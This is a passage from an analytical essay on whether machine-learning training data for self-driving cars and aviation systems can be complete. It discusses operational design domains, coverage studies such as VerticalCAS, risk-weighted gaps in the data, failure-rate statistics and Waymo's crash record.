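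Koopman acknowledges in a footnote that some people might object to the definition, and replies that their objections are really about whether developers can improve the training. This suggests a better test, which is to ask whether the failure would have disappeared if the developers had added more examples of the condition and changed nothing else. A failure that persisted would refute the diagnosis, and a company can check by retraining a copy of its software and running it in simulation.

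The answer is probably no for the fault in Waymo's December recall, since it began with a change of method and was remedied by a change of priorities. It could be yes for the closed lanes, at least where the cars failed to recognise the roadworks. Retraining results that separated recognition from planning would be much better evidence than another count of incidents, but Waymo has not published any.

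The distinction also affects how well accidents support the open-world argument. If every mistake is by definition a sign of missing data, a list of mistakes can't show how often data is missing. Koopman's claim that edge cases will never run out would then mean little more than that cars will always make some mistakes. That is almost certainly true, but it is also true of cars with plenty of data and faulty planning.

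### Which failures become public

The known incidents are not a random sample. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that Austin's school district reviewed its footage only after a Waymo car passed a bus in Atlanta. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem. The district could find the violations because it had fitted cameras to every bus the year before. A city without cameras on its buses could have had just as many violations without recording any. The attempt to pass the highway patrol became widely known because another driver filmed it.

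The selection of cases also favours common conditions over rare ones. When cars fail 24 times at the same kind of bus stop, people notice a pattern, regulators investigate and the company issues a recall. If the same cars had failed once in each of 24 unrelated, unusual situations, there might have been little or no news coverage, and probably no recall. Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of surprise would produce mostly scattered failures like these. So although most of the conditions in these cases are familiar, it doesn't follow that unfamiliar ones cause little harm. The cases do show that listing a condition is not enough to prevent failures in it.

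Unusual situations that a car handles well leave even less trace. The head of May Mobility gave Tech Brew the example of a person carrying a disco ball. If a robotaxi drove past that person without incident, the encounter would appear in no recall report. Without a count of such successes, nobody outside the company operating the cars can calculate how often unfamiliar conditions lead to failure. Waymo says its overall crash record compares well with that of human drivers, but that record doesn't separate familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones.

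The distance a fleet has driven does not show what is in its training set. The head of Motional, another robotaxi company, said in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, so the company built a system to search for the useful part. A fleet can pass thousands of school buses without its developers selecting many of those encounters for training. For each failure that leads to a recall, a regulator could ask two questions that the federal recall form has no field for: how many examples of the condition the training set contained beforehand, and whether adding more fixed the problem in simulation.

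## Does restricting where a system operates make its world finite?

One reply to the open-world argument is that a system doesn't have to operate in an open world. Its data need only be complete for its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, and the developer decides how large that domain is. If a self-driving car company has no snow scenes in its dataset, it can keep its cars off the road when it snows.

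According to this reply, nobody can list all the conditions in an open environment, but some useful systems don't have to work in one. This fits EASA's definition of completeness as coverage of the ODD. The reply succeeds only if developers can keep unlisted conditions out of the place where the system runs.

### How engineers describe a domain

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing the ODDs of automated vehicles, divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Each category contains narrower attributes, and the developer writes statements that include, exclude or conditionally allow them. For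 example, an ODD might include city streets, exclude snowfall, and allow rain only at speeds below 40 km/h.

Exclusions can save a lot of work. ASAM, a standards association with a machine-readable format for ODDs, gives the example of an ODD that excludes highways and speeds above 50 km/h. The manufacturer can then skip high-speed highway tests.

The developer also has to decide how to treat anything the description doesn't mention. ASAM's format offers two modes, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains. Permissive mode includes everything unspecified in the domain, and restrictive mode excludes it. Only restrictive mode could make a domain finite. It resembles the closed-world assumption but is easier to defend, because developers only have to keep the vehicle from operating in unlisted conditions, not assume that those conditions never occur.

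ISO leaves the level of detail to whoever writes the operational design domain (ODD), so one company could describe the same streets with ten attributes and another with a hundred. According to the AVSC, an industry consortium for automated vehicles, no third party can determine a vehicle's complete ODD through testing, so the manufacturer has to describe it. A regulator who wants to know whether the data cover the domain therefore has to start from the manufacturer's description.

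### One locomotive, one track and a cube

Engineers can also divide a large ODD into micro-ODDs, which are small enough to test thoroughly, and gradually add more. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) starts with a very small one. In a simulation of a railway yard in Munich, a shunting locomotive had to move from one particular track to another and stop, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. Schäfer and Cichon divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complicated.

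ODDs often name the obstacles a vehicle may meet, such as rabbits, but such lists can always be extended. Schäfer and Cichon instead represented obstacles with a cube, whose edges ranged from half a metre, the smallest object the system has to recognise, to three metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The software didn't need to identify an obstacle. It grouped the points from a laser scanner into clusters and checked whether any cluster overlapped the space the locomotive needed. They tested eight variations of the scenarios, each once without a cube and once with each of six cube sizes, for a total of 56 tests.

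Even in this small domain, the tests revealed several faults. The software detected cubes of up to almost two metres but missed larger ones, because its default settings didn't group their points properly. A developer who assumed that large obstacles are the easiest to detect might never have tested them. The software also stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track, because its map represented 1.5 km of partly curved track with only 27 points. When the track was clear, it failed to stop at its destination, because nobody had programmed it to do so.

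The cube replaces an endless list of named obstacles with two numbers, size and position. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that this could avoid the problem of completeness when developers seek a licence. The idea is promising, but a cube can stand in for other obstacles only if size and position determine whether the scanner detects them. A fallen cable has a very different shape, and the 56 tests give no evidence about whether the scanner would detect one. The study shows how to make a set of tests manageable, but because the obstacle detector used no machine learning, it doesn't show how to make training data complete.

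### A collision-avoidance system with five variables

A much stronger case for restriction comes from aviation. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center studied VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. They described its operational design domain (ODD) with five variables and divided each into bins.

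| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

At first there were 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues then assumed that the intruder flies level. They also ignored the previous advice, because it is used to stop the system from changing its advice every second and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

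They used the physics of flight to remove more. A conflict requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other vertically. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With t seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the vertical gap is at most

100 + 53t feet.

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the limit is about 633 feet, so a level intruder 1,000 feet above is not a threat. More than about 26 seconds before it, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. Stefani and colleagues also removed combinations in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, such as when the pilot's aircraft is below the intruder and descending. That rule eliminates about half of the 192,000 combinations, and the altitude limit eliminates about a fifth of the rest, leaving 76,416, a reduction of 60.2%.

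Coverage counts as sufficient only if every remaining combination, however unlikely, contains at least one data point. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, but these covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 2.62%. Before the physical constraints were applied, the same rows covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, an average of about 300 rows for each covered combination. The constraints therefore removed more than two-thirds of the combinations that the data had covered. Nobody had designed the earlier scenarios for coverage, and they repeated the same few kinds of encounter.

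The low percentage is less discouraging because the method also lists the 74,415 missing combinations. Adding one well-chosen data point for each would complete the grid and increase the number of rows by less than 4%. Engineers can simulate an encounter at any altitude and speed, so they could realistically generate all the missing points.

Completeness is achievable here because the surroundings can affect the system's advice only through a few known physical quantities. Engineers built VerticalCAS to calculate its advice from these five variables and no others, so the intruder's colour and the shape of the clouds make no difference unless they change one of the values. A camera, by contrast, supplies millions of pixel values, and nobody knows all the features of the world that can change them in ways that matter. But the instruments that supply VerticalCAS with its five values also work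 in the open world, and the grid doesn't cover faulty readings.

Most of the reduction came from simplification rather than physics. Fixing two variables cut the number of combinations by 99.7%, but an aircraft's designers can't make other pilots fly level. The rule about aircraft moving apart also assumes that the intruder flies level. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 500 feet below the intruder and descending at 1,000 feet per minute. If the intruder stays level, the gap grows, but if it descends at 2,000 feet per minute, the gap closes in 30 seconds. Allowing all 32 bins for the intruder's vertical speed would mean about 6.1 million combinations before any constraints. That may still be manageable in simulation, and Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the altitude limit for an intruder that climbs or descends. They present the study as a proof of concept and have not yet tried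 the method on an ODD with many more variables.

They also concede that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient for safety". A data point in a bin shows that someone tested the system there, not that it behaved correctly. Each point represents a range of 30 feet in altitude, 200 feet per minute in vertical speed and one second in time, and the advice could be right at that point but wrong elsewhere in the range. Running faulty code doesn't always reveal the fault, because the fault also has to disturb the program's internal state and the disturbance has to reach the output. A neural network may also represent two very different encounters internally in almost the same way, or two similar encounters very differently, so covering the inputs doesn't guarantee covering what the network has learned.

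### What a road ODD leaves open

An ODD restricts only the attributes it names. An ODD of dry city streets in daylight, at speeds below 50 km/h, excludes snow, night and fast roads, but it doesn't limit what pedestrians carry or what people paint on the sides of lorries. Restrictive mode puts everything unlisted outside the domain, but it can still be unclear what a listed entry covers. Suppose the ODD lists pedestrians, and one carries a ladder across the road. If "pedestrians" includes people with ladders, it presumably includes people carrying anything else, and the domain is open again. If it doesn't, the car has left its domain and can detect this only by detecting the ladder. Developers must therefore choose between broad entries that let in unlisted features and narrow entries that ordinary traffic will keep violating.

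More detail doesn't remove this choice. Abrecht and colleagues consider a single junction. A description for the software that plans the car's route through it can list the lanes, lights, signs and road users. A camera-based detector also needs the lighting, colours and textures described, and a detailed specification becomes impossible at the level of pixels. They conclude that a road ODD can only be coarse and approximate, and that determining all the relevant properties is practically impossible. If they are right, the strongest version of the open-world argument, that nobody knows all the features that matter, applies inside the ODD too.

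Engineers can also rule out fewer situations in a road ODD on physical grounds. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral project published in 2026, Rabe proposes treating an ODD as a set of scenarios and matching each data point to the scenarios it represents. Developers could then check whether every scenario has enough data. Rabe's constraints, like those for VerticalCAS, remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a highway. But no physical law prevents that, and a car could spin across the lanes after a collision. Stefani and colleagues could exclude encounters because an aircraft can't climb fast enough to produce a conflict, whereas many exclusions on a road depend on people behaving as they should.

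Even limits on known physical quantities can be wrong. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe an imaginary take-off function with an ODD that allows speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that during take-off. If the designers didn't mean to exclude such aircraft, they have missed a requirement and will discover it only in operation. But aircraft measure their own speed, so a simple comparison can show when one has passed the limit. This makes a wrong speed limit a much smaller problem than a variable nobody thought of. In the same example, the designers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the machine-learning model to altitudes of zero and above. Restricting where the system operates works here because the designers know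 what data they lack and an altimeter can enforce the restriction.

For roads, the list of variables is very long. Koopman and Fratrik compiled one in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), drawing on their work with many automated vehicle projects, and they call it "almost certainly incomplete". The ODD list includes the slope and grip of the road, glare, electromagnetic interference, lanes that change direction by time of day, local customs for negotiating with other drivers, out-of-date maps, and foreign variations such as blue stop signs. Separate lists cover objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and faults, with entries such as funeral processions, falling leaves and insects smashed on a sensor. Developers also have to consider combinations across all four lists.

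Koopman reprinted the ODD part in a blog post, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), and asked readers whether anything was missing. One reader suggested malicious exploitation, which the full paper covers only in its other lists. The post also shows why a boundary on a map is a weak restriction. Canton Avenue, unofficially the steepest street in the world, is less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. Its upper half is cobbled, and cars slide down it in winter. A developer who drew a circle around the city centre could include this street without realising it.

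Restriction still helps. Koopman and Fratrik note that many vehicles with limited ODDs won't have to handle everything on the lists. Keeping a vehicle out of snow and off highways should lower its dataset's missing mass, though not to zero.

### Detecting that the vehicle has left its domain

A vehicle can still encounter conditions that its operational design domain (ODD) excludes. Waymo's cars encountered floods, power cuts and road closures during ordinary service. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the real-world conditions in which a vehicle will have to operate, and acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers all of them. It therefore calls for vehicles to carry out a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, when they leave their ODD.

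Koopman and Fratrik make a similar demand. For every combination of conditions, developers should either ensure that the system handles it or declare it outside the intended domain, and the system must be able to detect when it has left that domain. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because a large fleet encounters unlikely events often. If a fleet drives a million miles a day, a condition that occurs once in a million miles will turn up about once a day.

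Some departures from the ODD are easy to detect. A clock shows whether it is still daytime, a satellite receiver shows whether the car is inside its service area, and fleet managers can check the weather forecast before sending a car out. But no instrument directly detects conditions the developers didn't list, so the vehicle needs a monitor for unfamiliar scenes. This brings back the problem of open-set recognition, and nobody can prove the monitor's training data complete either. ISO also wants developers to test vehicles in scenarios outside the ODD, but they can deliberately choose only scenarios somebody has thought of.

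The monitor may still have the easier task, because it only has to notice that a scene is unfamiliar, not decide how to respond. But a monitor that stopped the car at the slightest doubt would be useless, and stopping on a fast road can be dangerous. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is outside the domain, and the monitor detects 99% of these while raising a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary scenes. In ten million scenes, it would catch 99 of the 100 outside the domain and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of stops would be justified. Developers would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive.

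### Trains, shuttles and fenced sites

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) regard rail as an open world that is difficult to specify in advance and changes while the train is in service, even though a train can't leave its track. Their paper, *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describes safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. The project listed 22 AI-specific safety concerns and found suitable methods for many of them. But it couldn't demonstrate that the detector was reliable in corner cases, which would require a way to identify the corner cases of the ODD and a dependable way to recognise scenes unlike the training data. It also couldn't show that synthetic data were close enough to real data, which makes it harder to use them to fill gaps in the training data.

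Zeller and Schnitzer set aside one concern, that the obstacles would change over time, since "a human will not evolve" during the lifetime of a train. This argument is more convincing for trains than for cars. A train mainly has to detect that something is on the track, whereas a car has to predict how an electric scooter will move. Even so, a track across open country doesn't limit who walks onto it or what falls there.

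Metros are easier to automate, and Schäfer and Cichon cite them as sealed-off systems where automated trains already run. Tunnels and barriers keep most people and objects off the track, so the software doesn't have to recognise them. Factory buildings offer a similar advantage. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that fog and heavy rain greatly affect a regional train but generally don't affect automated vehicles indoors.

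Developers of a shuttle on a fixed public route can survey every slope, junction and permanent sign and film them in all seasons, so their data on the scenery could be close to complete. But the shuttle meets the same pedestrians, cyclists and lorries as a robotaxi in that city. A fenced port or mine would be a better candidate for a finite world, because its operator can turn away unfamiliar vehicles and require everyone on foot to wear the same vest. The restriction would depend on how well the operator enforced these rules, and animals and bad weather could still get in.

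The size of the area matters less than whether anyone controls what can affect the system. Five variables describe the ODD of VerticalCAS, even though it could work across a whole continent's airspace. By contrast, nobody can list everything that might pass through a single city junction. Engineers can gain control by designing a system with few inputs, as with VerticalCAS, and operators can gain it with barriers and rules about who may enter. Writing "no unlisted conditions" into an ODD doesn't prevent those conditions from occurring. A city could build separate, fenced lanes for its robotaxis, but they would then operate much like a metro.

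## Can data be complete enough for the risk at stake?

Restricting where a vehicle operates keeps it away from some unlisted conditions, but others will still turn up on any public road. Another reply to the open-world argument accepts this but holds that safety doesn't require data on every condition, as long as the missing conditions add only an acceptable amount of risk. Data that meet this standard are complete relative to consequences.

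The idea fits how carmakers already define safety. ISO 26262 defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk", as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) note in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A dataset could lack thousands of conditions and still support a claim of safety by this definition if the car copes with most of them and its mistakes in the rest do little harm.

### Known and unknown scenarios

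ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, builds this reply into its method. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Low sun behind a stop sign is a known hazardous scenario for a detector that glare can blind. A flooded underpass is an unknown hazardous scenario if the car would drive into it and nobody has thought of floods. Developers have to evaluate and reduce the risk in both hazardous areas. When a test drive reveals the flooded underpass, it becomes a known scenario that they can work on. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios are left, which would be impossible.

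The standard requires numbers for this argument. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) explains that developers set an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, such as a maximum rate of missed stop signs, and validation targets, which are values they can test to argue that the system meets the criterion. Burton expresses the criterion as a condition on probabilities:

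(probability of allowed inputs handled correctly) / (probability of all allowed inputs) ≥ acceptance criterion.

The allowed inputs are those that satisfy the developers' assumptions about where and how the system operates. A system can fail on countless inputs and still meet the risk requirement, as long as the combined probability of those inputs is small.

Burton concedes that nobody can fully describe the probabilities of inputs for something as complex as driving. Developers therefore estimate the failure rate from a test sample, which is reliable only if the sample resembles actual use. If a detector misses 4% of signs at night and 0.1% by day, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 2.05%. For a car that does a tenth of its driving at night, the true rate is 0.49%. A test set with hardly any night scenes would underestimate the failure rate, which is the more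 dangerous error.

ISO 21448 also covers the period after release, when manufacturers have to monitor vehicles in the field and deal with newly discovered hazards. The judgement that the residual risk is acceptable therefore stays open to revision, like other conclusions drawn from incomplete lists.

### Two datasets with the same missing mass

The risk from unseen conditions is the sum, over every condition that the data lack, of

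probability × average harm when the system meets the condition.

The average includes cases where the system copes and does no harm. Two datasets can have the same missing mass but very different risks. In the invented example below, dataset A lacks only odd situations that make the car brake needlessly, which costs $5 each time. Dataset B also lacks the case of a child on a sled in a crosswalk. The car hits the child in one of every ten such cases, and valuing that harm at $10 million gives an average of $1 million per case.

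| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of missing oddities, per scene | 0.002 | 0.001999 |
| Probability of the missing child on a sled, per scene | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Missing mass | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Risk from oddities, per scene | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Risk from the child on a sled, per scene | $0 | $1.00 |
| Total risk, per scene | $0.01 | $1.01 |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, puts the economic and social cost of US crashes at more than $800 billion a year. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so crashes cost about 27 cents a mile. If each scene is a mile of driving, the gaps in dataset A cost about a cent a mile, while those in dataset B cost almost four times as much per mile as human drivers' crashes.

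The example also bears on which data to collect with a limited budget. If the developers of the second car collect enough sled scenes for it to learn from, they reduce its missing mass by only 0.05% but its risk by 99%. Covering half of the oddities instead would nearly halve the missing mass but reduce the risk by only about 0.5%. Salay and Czarnecki point out that safety-critical cases are often rarer than others, so data from ordinary driving probably have gaps more like those of dataset B.

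A single total can obscure who is harmed. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a country where automated cars reduce road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a car that was speeding through a red light. Few people would accept this, despite the large drop in deaths. Koopman concludes that acceptable safety means meeting several separate limits, including one on shifting risk to vulnerable groups. ISO 21448 allows this approach, since developers set criteria for each safety goal. But the data then has to be complete enough for each limit separately, and a dataset may be good enough for passengers but not for children on foot.

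### Assuming the worst about what is missing

The main objection to the reply is that developers can't assign a severity to a condition that nobody has thought of, so they can't calculate the sum. Whoever filled in the second column of the table had to know that the data lacked a child on a sled.

Developers could try to estimate the risk from unseen conditions by weighting the Good-Turing method by severity. They would add up the harm associated with each condition that appears exactly once in the data, then divide by the number of samples. The result is right on average, by the same algebra as the ordinary version. But if a deadly condition occurs once in 100 million scenes, about 99% of datasets of a million scenes won't contain it, and it will add nothing to the estimate. In the other 1%, it will add a hundred times its true contribution. An estimate that is nearly always far too low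 or far too high is a poor basis for a safety case. Developers also need to recognise that a condition is dangerous before they can judge its severity, even if they have seen it.

The other answer is to assume that every unseen condition causes the worst possible harm. If no condition can cause more than a certain amount of harm, the risk from unseen conditions is at most the missing mass times that amount. This reasoning is sound and doesn't require anyone to imagine the conditions, but the limit it gives for road vehicles is too high to be useful. With a missing mass of 0.002 per mile and one death as the worst case, the developers could promise only that unseen conditions will kill no more than one person every 500 miles on average.

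Lowering that limit to the 2013 US death rate, which Kalra and Paddock give as 1.09 per 100 million miles, would require a missing mass of about one in 92 million. Even with the most favourable Good-Turing limit, 3.7 divided by the number of samples, this would take about 340 million independent miles in which no condition appeared exactly once. If the tail is heavy, some conditions will appear exactly once. The worst case may also be more than one death, since a car can hit a group of people and a whole fleet can make the same mistake on the same day.

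Assuming the worst works much better when the machine's design limits the harm. A 20 kg delivery robot moving at 4 mph has one ten-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 40 mph. Its developers can assume that it will hit something in every unfamiliar situation and may still find the risk of injury tolerable. Because this limit is physical, it doesn't depend on the data, but it covers only harm from the robot's own impact. A robot that blocks a fire engine could contribute to a death without touching anyone.

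### Counting harm instead of conditions

Developers can also bypass data coverage and measure how often the system does harm. If the chance of a failure in any one mile is p, and miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

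For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three again, applied to failures instead of conditions.

The calculation doesn't require a list of conditions, because cars on real roads meet each condition as often as it occurs, including conditions nobody has listed. Deaths count whatever their cause. Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of the formula to calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a failure to match US drivers. Applying it to each of their 2013 rates gives the following distances.

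| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Each death raises the required mileage, to about 435 million after one and 578 million after two. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving, because the estimate isn't that precise until about 96 people have died.

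*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's calculations use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection applies to Kalra and Paddock's larger figures, such as the 5 billion miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement, but not to their 275 million miles, which they derived without that distribution. Over 5 billion miles, even the improved fleet would have about 44 deaths, enough for the Gaussian distribution to be tolerably accurate. Even with a better method for small counts, deaths are too rare to measure quickly.

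Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive such distances before putting the cars on the market. The evidence from driving accumulates after release, while the public bears the risk. A first safety case therefore has to rest on other evidence, and data coverage is one of the few kinds available at that stage.

### The limits of a clean record

In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running continuously. Road deaths are much easier to measure because they are more frequent. At 25 mph, the US rate is about one per 3.7 million hours, so a large robotaxi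 fleet can gather enough evidence in years.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, running several independently written programs side by side. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But no feasible amount of testing can confirm independence at such low rates. Independence is also clearly doubtful for learned systems, because two networks trained on data without electric scooters may well both fail when a scooter appears.

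Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no information about the failure rate, treats all rates as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another x hours without one is

t / (t + x).

After 275 million miles without a death, an observer with no prior reason to expect a safe system should give even odds that the next 275 million will also be free of deaths. An observer with good reason to expect safety can be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as a careful development process could justify the extreme confidence that aircraft systems require.

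### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, far more than anyone had in 2016. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than comparable human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Its published figures work out to about 182 injury crashes against an expected 1,023, and about three of the serious crashes against an expected 58. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

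This is strong evidence about injuries. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Luck doesn't easily explain the low number of serious crashes either. The upper end of the usual 95% interval for a count of three is about 8.8, which is 15% of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

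The record also gives an upper limit on the harm from gaps in Waymo's training data. Any injury crash caused by a condition missing from the data is among the 182, so the gaps caused at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 from all causes for human drivers. This is the best support for the view that data can be good enough without being complete.

The limit applies only where Waymo collected the miles. The comparison covers surface streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, and Waymo says none of its current cities has appreciable snowfall. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Koopman counts such violations as safety incidents in their own right.

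The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles happens to be close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure requires a record without any deaths, and Waymo's comparison does not count fatal crashes separately. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three can have been fatal, unless police reports were missing for others. The national rate for 2013 would also mean about three deaths over that distance, so this upper limit is not enough to show an improvement. The national rate is also a crude comparison, since it includes freeways and motorcycles. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people too, but an unusual condition can be deadly without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

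### Software that keeps changing

Waymo drove those miles with more than one version of its software. Burton's *Are we nearly there yet?* (University of York, 2020) considers a target of one collision in 3.85 million km. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes 11.6 million km of collision-free testing, and developers would have to start again each time they changed the function or its environment. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes a similar caution from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so its technology today may differ from what drove many of the recorded miles.

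Waymo pools miles from different software releases because smaller groups of miles give less statistical power, and because researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. It uses a separate approval process to judge whether each new release is safe. These are fair reasons to pool miles when estimating past performance. Predicting how the next release will perform is harder, because a single update can introduce a fault, as one did in August 2025 when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses.

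How quickly a fleet could detect a bad release depends on the kind of harm. If a release drives 25 million miles before it is replaced, Waymo would usually have about 17 injury crashes, while drivers at its human benchmark would have about 94. A release as bad as the human benchmark would therefore soon stand out. But at the national rate, the same distance would produce only about 0.27 deaths, so a release could double the risk of death and be replaced before anyone had evidence of it. The pooled record is therefore better evidence about how Waymo develops and approves software than about any particular version, and using it to predict the next version means assuming that the process will keep working.

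Near misses can provide evidence sooner than crashes because they are far more common. Burton suggests using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest or smallest values in a record to still more extreme ones. Engineers could record how close the car came to a collision in each encounter and use the closest calls to estimate how often it will collide. But the extrapolation assumes that crashes are extreme versions of the recorded near misses, and a car that never notices floods may drive into one without any earlier near misses.

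### Coping with surprises on the road

Developers can also reduce the harm from unseen conditions with a runtime monitor, a component that checks for danger while the car is driving and triggers a safe response. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple monitor that compares a mobile robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle on a laser scanner. Like the obstacle detector in the simulated railway yard, this monitor needs no training examples of the obstacle.

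On a road this is too crude to be the only safeguard. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a laser can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. The scanner also can't read a construction worker's sign. More sophisticated monitors look for unfamiliar images, but an unfamiliar image may be harmless and a familiar one dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. That is a better test, but it requires examples of the system going wrong. Stopping also has risks. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, and its reduction in these is only 48%, compared with 96% at intersections. The published figures don't show how many followed an unexpected stop.

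When the car is uncertain, it can request help from a person. Koopman thinks robotaxis need remote assistants to be workable, except in highly constrained settings, and sets four conditions for relying on them. The car has to detect when it needs help, the assistant has to understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the company has to keep the assistant's mistakes rare. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin violated the last condition, and the number of requests during San Francisco's power cut left too little time to resolve them.

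The hardest condition to meet may be that the car requests help when it needs it, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If a car requests help in 90% of the situations it can't handle, and assistants resolve 98% of those requests, about 12% of the situations remain unresolved. Perfect assistants would reduce this only to 10%, while raising the request rate to 95% with the same assistants would reduce it to about 7%. Waymo's crash record measures the cars and the remote staff together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone. This hardly matters for a safety case, as long as the company keeps enough staff as the fleet grows.

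Field monitoring can also test the assumptions behind a release. If a safety case is based on at most one new kind of surprise per million miles, a fleet should log no more than about ten in its first 10 million miles. If the assumption is correct, there is less than a 5% chance of 16 or more, so a count that high is good reason to restrict the service or investigate. The count can provide a warning long before there are enough deaths to estimate a death rate, provided that staff also log surprises that ended harmlessly. Koopman urges companies to fix a problem the first time they see it, but that works only if the first occurrence is survivable, which it may not be for the rarest and most severe conditions.

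## If human drivers are licensed without completeness, why not machines?

People also meet situations on the road that nobody prepared them for, and governments let them drive anyway. A learner who practises for 60 hours at an average of 20 mph covers 1,200 miles, probably without meeting a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. The learner then passes a short test and may drive alone for decades. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200,000 times the learner's practice distance without a human driver. According to the parity argument, requiring complete data from a developer is a double standard if nobody requires complete experience from the learner.

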